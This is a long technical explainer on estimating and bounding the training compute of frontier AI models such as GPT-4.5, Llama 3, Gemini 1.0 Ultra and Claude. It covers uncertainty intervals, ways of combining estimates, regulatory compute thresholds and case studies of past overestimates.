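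Simulation is more useful when the inputs don't fit those assumptions. The program can reject any trial with more chips than OpenAI had, or make one input depend on another. Chips and days might be negatively correlated if OpenAI planned a certain amount of training and ran it for longer because it had fewer chips. A correlation of −0.5 lowers the 80% factor for GPT-4.5 from 1.8 to 1.6. The correlation could also be positive if a single source exaggerated both numbers, and a correlation of +0.5 raises the factor to 2.0.

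Cottier and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the uncertainty in their estimates of training costs. For the ratio of server cost to chip cost, they chose a 90% range of 1.3 to 2.1, wider than the range in their data. They found that their estimates of the cost of buying a GPU cluster were usually accurate to within a factor of two. The cost of a training run on GPUs has more uncertain inputs, and its 90% interval ran from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate.

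The median is usually the best single figure to report from a simulation, because a few very high results can raise the mean. For GPT-4.5, the mean would be about 2.9e26 FLOP for this reason.

### What Epoch AI's labels mean

Many published estimates have a label instead of an interval. Epoch AI uses three labels in its database and defines each as a 90% interval:

| Label | True value probably within | Typical reason |
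|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x | The developer reported the details, or only utilization is a guess |
| Likely | 10x | Another important detail is missing, such as the number format |
| Speculative | About 31x | Chips and training time are themselves estimates |

The intervals widen by half a power of ten at each step, which explains the 31. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the definitions date from June 2024, so labels in older copies of the data may mean something different.

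Each entry has one uncertainty label for its compute, parameter count and dataset size. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, the label describes the most uncertain of the three, so the compute figure may be more certain than the label suggests.

When the notes on a model give an interval for its compute, the interval is a better guide to the uncertainty than the label. For example, *Compute-intensive models*, a spreadsheet from the database, labels GPT-4 Speculative, but the notes give a 90% interval of 8.2e24 to 4.4e25 FLOP, which is only a factor of 2.3 either side of the geometric midpoint.

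A label can also overstate the quality of the evidence. Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP uses its own labels, which sometimes seem to describe the method more than the evidence. The list gives 2.5e25 FLOP for ByteDance's Doubao-pro and labels the estimate "high-precision" because it is based on parameter and token counts. The spreadsheet labels the same figure Speculative. The parameter count of 500 billion comes from a post on Xueqiu, a Chinese investment site, and the token count assumes that ByteDance trained on a tenth of a reported 500 terabytes of data.

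### Weighting two estimates

The simplest way to combine two estimates is to take their geometric mean, which gives them equal weight. Epoch AI did this for Llama 3 70B. Counting operations gave 6.3e24 FLOP, and chip-hours with an assumed utilization of 43% gave 9.8e24 FLOP. Epoch AI therefore recorded 7.9e24 FLOP.

Equal weights make little sense here, because Meta published both the parameter count and the number of tokens. The chip-hours would give the same estimate as the operation count if utilization was 28%, which is plausible for a run with some idle time. Averaging therefore moved a good estimate 25% in the wrong direction. Epoch AI used 6.3e24 for the same model in its test of the benchmark method.

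A better method gives each estimate a weight equal to the inverse of its variance. For two estimates C₁ and C₂:

σ = ln(90% factor) ÷ 1.645

w = 1 ÷ σ²

ln(combined) = (w₁ × ln C₁ + w₂ × ln C₂) ÷ (w₁ + w₂)

Combined σ = 1 ÷ √(w₁ + w₂)

If the operation count for Llama 3 70B is accurate to within a factor of 1.1 and the hardware estimate to within a factor of 1.5, the operation count gets 95% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 6.4e24 FLOP.

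*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, compared the two estimates for 23 models for which both calculations were possible. The estimates typically differed by a factor of 1.4. The study suggests that regulators use their harmonic mean, 2 ÷ (1/C₁ + 1/C₂). This is an odd choice for enforcing a threshold, because the harmonic mean is lower than the geometric mean whenever the estimates differ. For example, estimates of 8e24 and 1.3e25 have a geometric mean of 1.02e25, just above the EU's threshold of 1e25, but a harmonic mean of 9.9e24, just below it.

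### Two figures for GPT-4.5

Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25 FLOP, a figure it almost certainly imputed from benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives that explanation for a group of five models that includes GPT-4.5, and the notes in *Compute-intensive models* confirm the method for the other four: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GLM-4-Plus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

In Epoch AI's tests of the method, the 90% interval for the error reached a factor of 5. Using that for the benchmark figure and 2.2 for the hardware figure gives:

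| | Estimate | 90% factor | σ | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 2.6e26 | 2.2 | 0.47 | 81% |
| Benchmarks | 6.4e25 | 5 | 0.98 | 19% |
| Combined | 2.0e26 | 2.0 | 0.43 | |

Inverse-variance weighting always produces a combined estimate that looks more precise than either input, however much the inputs disagree. If one estimate is 1e25 and another is 1e27, each supposedly accurate to within a factor of 3, the formula gives 1e26 to within a factor of 2.2. That interval excludes both inputs. The formula assumes that the inputs are independent and unbiased, and whoever makes the estimate has to check this separately.

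The estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute from test scores and from chip counts are mostly independent, since the test scores don't depend on satellite images of data centers and the chip count doesn't depend on test scores. Estimates of the model's training cost can't serve as a third source, because Epoch AI calculated the cost from the same number of chips and days. Counting dependent estimates separately makes the result look more precise than it is. If three copies of one figure, each accurate to within a factor of 3, were combined as if they were independent, the result would appear accurate to within a factor of 1.9.

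A fourfold gap between the two estimates doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong. Their errors combine, by the usual square-root formula, to a factor of about 6, so the gap should be smaller than sixfold nine times out of ten. Even if both error ranges were right, a gap of fourfold or more would occur about one time in five.

The benchmark method tends to overestimate the compute of newer models, and GPT-4.5 came out seven months after Llama 3.1 405B. If training methods improve by a factor of 3.5 a year, correcting for this would halve the benchmark estimate to about 3.1e25 FLOP. The two estimates would then differ by a factor of eight, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in 20.

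The benchmark figure may be too low for other reasons. The largest model in Epoch AI's published test took 3.8e25 FLOP to train. If the hardware estimate is right, GPT-4.5 took nearly seven times as much, which is outside the range in which anyone has checked the method. GPT-4.5's training run also had technical problems early on, and OpenAI may have gained less from its compute than usual.

The hardware estimate could be too high, because training was slow at first and used several clusters, which may have lowered utilization. But these problems would have to be severe to explain the gap. With the midpoint values for chips and days, utilization would have to be under 10% to give 6.4e25 FLOP. Even with all three inputs at their low ends, the result is 9.2e25 FLOP.

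### Deciding between them

When two estimates differ by a factor of four, looking for more evidence is better than averaging them. For GPT-4.5, the additional evidence favors the hardware estimate, although none of it is strong.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, it wrote that "with every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities". *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* took this as a hint that the model might have used ten times as much compute as GPT-4o. Ten times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4o would be 3.8e26 FLOP. But OpenAI didn't name a baseline in that remark, and the GPT-4o figure also comes from benchmark scores.

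Prices support the same conclusion. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, OpenAI charged 15 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and 10 times as much per output token. Epoch AI's benchmark figures imply that GPT-4.5 took only 1.7 times as much training compute as GPT-4o. The simpler explanation for the price gap is that GPT-4.5 is a much larger model, though OpenAI could have set a high price for commercial reasons. If GPT-4.5 had just three times as many active parameters as GPT-4o and was trained on the same number of tokens, its training would have taken about 1.1e26 FLOP.

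Epoch AI's article on GPT-5 also fits poorly with its listed figure of 6.4e25 FLOP for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, which it put at around $500 million. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, 6.4e25 FLOP would cost only $90 million. This shows that Epoch AI's staff found a higher figure more believable, but it isn't independent evidence if they had the same cluster in mind.

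It is best to use the hardware estimate and widen its interval. Allowing for possible bias with an additional factor of 2, at the 90% level, raises the total uncertainty factor from 2.2 to 2.8. This gives 2.6e26 FLOP, with a 90% interval of 9e25 to 7e26.

This range is still much narrower than the one Epoch AI's rules would suggest. Both the chip count and the duration are estimates, which normally makes a figure Speculative. That label's factor of 31 would put the upper end at about 8e27 FLOP. At 40% utilization, all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2024 would have needed about 20 months to reach that total. Hardware limits like this are a good reason to calculate an interval for an important model instead of relying on its label.

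### Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2

Epoch AI combined several kinds of evidence for two other models on its list. It estimated 5.0e25 FLOP for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra from benchmark scores and what *Compute-intensive models* calls "guesstimates" about the hardware. The spreadsheet lists 57,000 of Google's TPU v4 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.75e14 FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, those chips would take about 92 days to perform 5.0e25 operations, which is a reasonable length for a run in 2023.

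The hardware part of the estimate depends heavily on the assumed training duration. If training took three to six months, the geometric midpoint is 4.2 months and the result is 7.0e25 FLOP. Extending the range down to one month lowers the midpoint to 2.4 months and the result to 4.0e25 FLOP. Adding an unlikely low value to be safe therefore lowers the central estimate as well as widening the interval.

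Epoch AI labels its training compute estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra as "Speculative." The estimate partly depends on benchmark scores, so studies of how scores relate to compute should exclude it.

Epoch AI estimated that Mistral Large 2 was trained with 2.1e25 FLOP and labeled the estimate "Likely". It based the estimate on the cluster that Mistral may have used, the likely increase in compute over the first Mistral Large, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

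The second of these clues carries over any error in the estimate for the first Mistral Large. For that estimate, Epoch AI assumed that Mistral spent €20 million on H100s at €1.90 an hour, with 30% utilization. But according to the notes, Mistral spent less than €20 million, so Epoch AI may have treated an upper limit as the actual cost.

The parameter count offers another check. Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters. By the 6ND rule, Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP would require about 29 trillion training tokens. Meta used 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B, which came out a day earlier. With that many tokens, Mistral Large 2 would have taken 1.2e25 FLOP. This suggests that the true figure may be closer to the EU's threshold, though Epoch AI's estimate could still be right if Mistral used more tokens than Meta.

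### The chance that a model exceeds a threshold

An estimate above a legal threshold doesn't mean that the model is certainly above it. If the error follows a bell curve on the log scale, the probability is:

P(above threshold) = Φ( ln(estimate ÷ threshold) ÷ σ )

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. Spreadsheets calculate it with NORM.S.DIST(z, TRUE). For the hardware estimate of GPT-4.5 and California's threshold of 1e26 FLOP, z is ln(2.55) ÷ 0.47, or about 2, which gives a 98% probability that the model's training compute exceeded the threshold.

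Other ways of using the evidence give different answers:

| Evidence for GPT-4.5 | Median | 90% interval | Chance above 1e26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 2.6e26 | 1.2e26–5.6e26 | 98% |
| Hardware, widened for bias | 2.6e26 | 9e25–7e26 | 93% |
| Weighted average | 2.0e26 | 9.7e25–4.0e26 | 94% |
| 80% chance that the widened hardware estimate is right, 20% that the benchmark estimate is | 2.2e26 | 3.3e25–6.8e26 | 81% |
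| Benchmarks | 6.4e25 | 1.3e25–3.2e26 | 32% |

The fourth row is a mixture, which suits cases where one estimate is probably sound and the other has a serious fault. Unlike a weighted average, a mixture widens when the estimates disagree. The 80% and 20% weights are judgments, and anyone who publishes a mixture should state them.

The same calculation works with Epoch AI's labels, although the results are crude. Mistral Large 2, estimated at 2.1e25 FLOP to within a factor of 10, has a 70% chance of exceeding the EU's threshold. Gemini 1.0 Ultra has a higher estimate, but its chance is only 78% because its label means the estimate could be off by a factor of 31. For GPT-4, the probability is 64% using the label and about 90% using the interval in the notes.

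Probabilities also help in estimating how many models exceed a compute threshold. Suppose the 33 models on Epoch AI's list each have an 85% chance of being above 1e25 FLOP, and the 22 models that Epoch couldn't rule out each have a 20% chance. The expected number above the threshold is 33 × 0.85 + 22 × 0.20, or about 32. The true number could be quite different if many of the estimates share a mistake, such as a bias in the benchmark method.

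### The precision that the EU asks of developers

Developers subject to the EU's rules have to estimate their own training compute, and they have the internal records to do it well. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let them choose any method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission says it allows a margin partly because developers may have to make the estimate before training ends.

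If a developer reports 1e25 FLOP, the true figure could therefore be between 7e24 and 1.3e25. The guidelines don't attach a probability to the margin, so it isn't directly comparable with a 90% interval, but it is far narrower than the factor of 3 that Epoch AI allows for its best estimates. With a 30% margin, it is unclear whether a model is above the EU's threshold only when the reported figure is between about 7.7e24 and 1.4e25, compared with a range of 3.3e24 to 3e25 for a factor of 3.

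An outsider can sometimes meet the EU's standard. If a developer publishes its chip-hours and number format, and utilization was between 30% and 50%, the true figure will be within 25% of an estimate that assumes 40%. The plain 6ND figure for DeepSeek-V3 would also pass, since corrections for attention and other omissions raise it by 22%. *Measuring Training Compute*, guidance from an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, sets a stricter standard. It accepts approximations only if together they change the total by less than 5%, so the 6ND figure would fail.

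Two of the Commission's own worked examples might not meet its margin. They convert published chip-hours into FLOP by assuming 50% utilization. If the true utilization was 30%, the correct figures would be 40% lower than the ones in the guidelines.

Differences in what developers count can matter more than the 30%. If a developer generates 100 private synthetic examples and trains on the best 10, the guidelines require it to count the compute used to generate all 100. Under the guidelines, it need not count the compute used to train a parent model for distillation, although the law blog Technology's Legal Edge says otherwise. An outsider who compares an estimate of a final training run with a developer's official figure should therefore adjust for synthetic data before treating the difference as an error.

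## Estimates that later proved wrong

An error range is reliable only if the estimator understands what the developer did. In the worst recorded failures, someone had misunderstood a training run or repeated a number with no calculation behind it, and no reasonable interval around the estimate would have included the true value.

### The architecture search of 2019

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated the carbon emissions from training several language models. Its highest figure by far, 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, was for the neural architecture search at Google that produced a model called the Evolved Transformer. In such a search, software trains thousands of candidate models to find a better design.

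Google's researchers had published the number of training steps in the search, 979 million, but not its energy use. Strubell and colleagues assumed that each step took as long as a step in training the large version of the original transformer, which needed 84 hours for 300,000 steps on eight Nvidia P100 chips:

979,000,000 ÷ 300,000 × 84 ≈ 274,000 hours on eight chips, or 2.2 million chip-hours

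They then multiplied by the power of the hardware, the average overhead of a data center and the average emissions of US electricity.

Two years later, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) put the true emissions at 3.2 tons, 88 times lower. Patterson's team included the people who had run the search, and they knew they had tested the candidates on a small stand-in task to save time and money, with a smaller model and an eighth as much text in each step. The earlier estimate had not accounted for this.

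| Assumption in 2019 | What Google did | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 32,768 tokens on eight chips | Batches of 4,096 tokens on one chip | 8x too high |
| Large transformer | Base transformer | 2.3x too high |
| P100 chips | Google's more efficient TPU v2 chips | 3.3x too high |
| Data center overhead of 58% | Overhead of 10% | 1.4x too high |
| Average US electricity | Nearly the same emissions per kilowatt-hour | Almost none |
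| All together | | 88x too high |

Only the first two rows concern computation, and together they account for a factor of 18.7. The rest of the factor of 88 comes from the efficiency of the chips and the building, so quoting 88 as the error in compute overstates that error almost fivefold.

The missing details were public. Google's original paper described the stand-in task, but it scattered the facts over several subsections, and the 2021 team agreed that this made the true cost hard to work out. An outsider who found the right configuration could have come close with a simple count. The base transformer has 65 million parameters, so the 6ND rule gives:

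6 × 6.5e7 × (4,096 × 9.79e8) ≈ 1.6e21 FLOP

Google's figure for the search is 2.9e21 FLOP, less than twice as high.

The 2019 paper's own table contained evidence of the mistake. Besides the 2.2 million P100-hours, it lists 32,623 hours on one TPU v2 for the same search, which Strubell and colleagues based on Google's statement that the base model needed 10 hours for 300,000 steps. If both figures were right, one TPU would be as fast as 67 P100s. Google's later figures put the ratio at 3.6. Dividing 67 by 3.6 gives 18.6, almost exactly the factor by which the paper overestimated the computation.

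The mistake spread widely. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) counted more than 1,000 papers that cited the 2019 study as a source on machine learning's emissions. They also say the study led to a prediction in *IEEE Spectrum* that training a future model would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month.

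Some papers that cited the study mistook its estimate for the search, which Google ran once, for an estimate of training the Evolved Transformer. Training the medium-sized version takes 120 TPU-hours and emits 2.4 kilograms, so their emissions figure was about 120,000 times too high. Their computation figure was about 5,100 times too high, because the search took 272 times as much chip time as one training run and the estimate for the search was already 18.7 times too high. Strubell and colleagues had made this mistake more likely by listing the search under the heading "Training one model".

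### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In March 2025 the newsletter One Useful Thing corrected its claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to the correction, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted, Anthropic had told the author that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model".

The newsletter gave a lower limit, so only the minimum error can be calculated. If Epoch AI's central estimate of 3.4e25 FLOP is right, the limit was about three times too high. Across Epoch AI's range, the limit would be anywhere from barely too high to nine times too high. The correction can't be used to test Epoch AI's figure, because that figure relies on what Anthropic said about the model's cost at the same time as the correction.

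An error of a factor of three is ordinary in this field, but this one mattered because the two figures fall on opposite sides of 1e26 FLOP, which later became California's legal threshold.

The error probably came from assuming that a new and better model must be larger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was clearly better than its predecessor, and it came out within days of Grok-3 and GPT-4.5, which probably did take more than 1e26 FLOP. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's loss curve, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a pretraining loss of 0.279. On Anthropic's internal capability index, they score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. The simplest explanation is that the three models share a pretrained base and Anthropic improved the later ones through post-training, although equal loss doesn't prove it.

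The correction also included the prediction that "future models will be much bigger", so it was reasonable to expect Anthropic's models to pass 1e26 FLOP soon. That expectation turned out to be wrong for most of the Claude models released in 2026.

### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. McCandlish said that "most of the Claude models we released this year" took less than 1e26 FLOP, including some "that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". In an article on pretraining loss published the same day, Kaplan made the same claim and added that many of the models had used "considerably less".

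The claim did not specify whether the total included reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, links to a further post in which McCandlish confirmed that it did. The limit therefore applies to training compute as a whole, and nobody can defend a higher estimate by arguing that Anthropic left out post-training.

In the same thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 series:

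| | Earlier estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Chips | Equivalent of 50,000 H100s | Equivalent of 25,000 H100s |
| Training compute by the 6ND rule | 3.0e26 FLOP | 7.3e25 FLOP |

Nesov started from the amount of hardware Anthropic probably used and assumed that Anthropic trained the model in 8 bits. The parameter count also had to fit Anthropic's prices, and to check this Nesov assumed that Anthropic used 60–70% of the chips' capacity when serving the model. Nesov now guesses about 40%. At lower utilization, a smaller model takes the same chip time and so fits the same price.

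If the statement covers these models, the earlier estimate was at least three times too high. The error could be larger, because Nesov's estimate of 3.0e26 covered only the initial pretraining, while Anthropic's limit also includes everything after it.

It is harder to tell which input was wrong. At 120 tokens per parameter, a model with fewer than about 370 billion active parameters would stay under 1e26 FLOP. So would a model with 650 billion active parameters trained on fewer than 26 trillion tokens. Nesov chose his new figures to fit the limit, and they are one of many plausible combinations, so they shouldn't be cited as something Anthropic revealed. When the number of tokens is a multiple of the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so the cut from 650 to 450 billion parameters accounts for a factor of about two in the fourfold reduction.

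In the same revision, Nesov lowered a forecast for Anthropic's next large model, again fourfold, from 6e27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic to a new guess of 1.5e27 FLOP in 16-bit. Anthropic has delayed that model's pretraining until January 2027. Both original figures relied on the same assumption about number formats, so one disclosure undermined both.

### What the statement leaves open

Anthropic hasn't named the exceptions. Nesov thinks that Opus 4.5 through 4.8 are probably below 1e26 FLOP and that Opus 5.0 may be too. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could be above it, and so could Opus 5.5. Strictly speaking, the statement doesn't cover Opus 4.5, because that model came out in November 2025.

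Smaller models also count toward "most". In autumn 2026 Anthropic had four current models that had gone through post-training together: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. If Fable alone took more than 1e26 FLOP, most of the four would still have taken less. The remark about models that pushed the frontier implies that some leading models are also below the limit, but not how many.

It is also unclear how Anthropic counts the compute of teacher models and synthetic data. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly by distillation from Mythos 5. If so, its total could be under 1e26 FLOP when only its own training is counted, but over 1e26 when a share of the teacher's compute is included.

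Epoch AI's speculative figure of 1.5e26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 has not been disproved, because that model dates from May 2025 and the statement does not cover it. Opus 4 could have taken more compute than its successors if Anthropic's methods improved quickly, as Kaplan argues they did. But if a later Opus model below the limit was built on the same pretrained base, the pretraining of Opus 4 must also have been below the limit. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether a later model shares that base.

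David Sacks's argument against a lower legal threshold included a figure of roughly 1e27 FLOP for leading models. That is more than ten times too high for most Claude models of 2026, though it could still be right for the largest models of Anthropic or its competitors.

### GPT-4's 100 trillion parameters

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, many people repeated a rumor that it would have 100 trillion parameters. A popular chart showed the number as a huge circle beside a dot for GPT-3's 175 billion. The rumor seems to have started with Andrew Feldman, the head of the chip company Cerebras, who mentioned the number to Wired in 2021 and attributed it to conversations with OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed the rumor in an interview two months before the release.

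OpenAI has never published GPT-4's parameter count, so the size of the error has to be estimated from a leak. The rumored figure was 56 times the reported total of 1.8 trillion parameters, and about 360 times the 280 billion that GPT-4 reportedly uses for each token. A commenter on the LessWrong post *my picture of the present in ai* gives weak support for the leak. Nvidia's chief executive has shown slides based on a model with 2 trillion parameters, and the commenter suspects that Nvidia modeled it on GPT-4.

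The damage to a compute estimate depends on what else goes into the formula. With the leaked 13 trillion tokens, 100 trillion parameters would give 7.8e27 FLOP, about 370 times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. With Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the result is:

6 × 1e14 × (20 × 1e14) = 1.2e30 FLOP

The 25,000 A100s that OpenAI reportedly used would have needed about 14,000 years to do that much arithmetic.

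Even before the leak, a rough memory calculation would have cast doubt on the rumor. At two bytes each, 100 trillion parameters take up 200 terabytes. An A100 has at most 80 gigabytes of memory, so OpenAI would have needed 2,500 of them just to hold one copy of the model. That was physically possible, but it would have made a product for the general public extremely expensive to run.

### Estimates that disclosure supported

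Other outside estimates have been accurate, mostly where the developer had already published the important inputs. For GPT-3, the 6ND rule gives 3.15e23 FLOP from 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and OpenAI's own total is 3.14e23. OpenAI probably used much the same formula, as Meta probably did for Llama 3.1 405B.

The hardware method would have been less accurate for GPT-3. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* reports, based on information from OpenAI, that the V100 chips ran at 24.6 TFLOP/s, 20% of their peak. At that speed, training took the equivalent of 14.8 days on 10,000 chips. An outsider who knew the chip time and assumed 40% utilization would have estimated 6.4e23 FLOP, twice the true figure. Assuming 30% would have given 1.5 times the true figure.

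The same paper tested two online calculators that estimate a model's emissions from its hardware, training time and location. The first gave results between 0.53 and 1.64 times the team's own figures, and the second between 0.91 and 2.42 times. These are errors in emissions, not compute, but they give an idea of how accurate a simple formula is when the user knows which chips ran and for how long. The 2019 estimate failed because its assumptions about those inputs were wrong.

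OpenAI's loss curve supports Epoch AI's assumption that o1 and o3 were built on a base model at least as capable as GPT-4o. According to 机器之心, o1 has almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, and o3's is only slightly lower. This doesn't confirm that the models took more than 1e25 FLOP, because Epoch AI inferred its compute figure for GPT-4o from benchmark scores.

Amodei's remark about the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also roughly fits Epoch AI's benchmark estimate, and OpenAI confirmed the width that Carlini and colleagues had recovered for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

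### Recurring causes

The most damaging errors came from misidentifying what was being estimated. Strubell and colleagues used the right number of steps but applied it to the wrong model, and some of their readers then took the result to describe the wrong activity. Better power or emissions figures would not have corrected either mistake. Their power figure was too low, which partly offset the overestimate. They put each P100 and its share of the server at 189 watts, while Google measured 296 watts on a similar task, with more of the surrounding equipment included. Before calculating, an estimator should write down which model, run and stage each number describes.

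People also tend to attribute better performance to more compute. This probably caused the error for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it will cause more errors if Kaplan is right. He expects a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 1e26 FLOP in one training run, because better methods now contribute most of the improvement. If so, a much stronger model is very weak evidence of a larger run.

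Several inputs to Nesov's estimate depended on one another. The compute figure came from an assumed chip count and number format, and the parameter count came from that compute figure and the token ratio. The model's price seemed to confirm the parameter count, but it fitted only because of another assumption, about utilization. Figures can be consistent in this way and still be four times too high, so an estimator should count how many of them come from observation. The price was one of the few that did in this estimate.

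The 100-trillion rumor and the 2019 emissions figure both spread because people repeated a number without its derivation. Anyone who checked would have found no calculation behind the rumor and the two inconsistent rows in the 2019 calculation.

Comparing an estimate with the available hardware would have shown that the GPT-4 rumor was false, but it would not have helped with Anthropic's models. Anthropic had more than enough chips to train all of them with over 1e26 FLOP, but chose to use its chips in other ways. This check misses most wrong estimates because the developer had enough hardware to make them possible.

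### Which errors come to light

All four of these errors were overestimates. That is weak evidence that outsiders usually guess too high, because developers choose which mistakes to correct. Google had a good reason to answer a claim that its research was 88 times as polluting as it was, and Anthropic benefits from a reputation for efficiency. A developer has less reason to correct an underestimate, especially if the true figure would put its model above a legal threshold.

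Epoch AI's test of benchmark imputation avoids part of this problem because it included every suitable model with known compute, not just those whose developers had complained about an estimate. Five of the seven estimates were too high and two were too low. Seven estimates are too few to establish a general bias, and the test covers only models whose developers were open about their training.

Most estimates for closed models have never been tested. Epoch AI lists 33 models and attributes only Inflection-2's compute figure to a direct report from the developer, though Meta also published a figure for Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI has never confirmed or corrected the estimate for GPT-4, on which several other estimates depend. An estimate that the developer has not corrected may still be wrong.

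The corrections that do appear are made in support of an argument. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish acknowledged that publishing compute figures creates a competitive disadvantage but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that lawmakers lower the threshold for large developers from 1e26 to 1e25 FLOP, and the disclosure supports its case that the higher threshold misses capable models. This motive doesn't make the statement less believable, because a lower threshold would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation and a false claim about compute would be risky for a company that has to answer to regulators. The motive does help explain why Anthropic released a limit, which was enough for its argument, rather than a figure for each model.

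McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, while admitting that Anthropic can't see their data. Nesov's estimate for Anthropic was about four times too high, but the same correction may not apply to other companies. Dividing every estimate for OpenAI, Google and xAI by four would assume that they train as efficiently as Anthropic. If McCandlish is right, the adjusted estimates would be too low, and those companies would have little reason to correct them.
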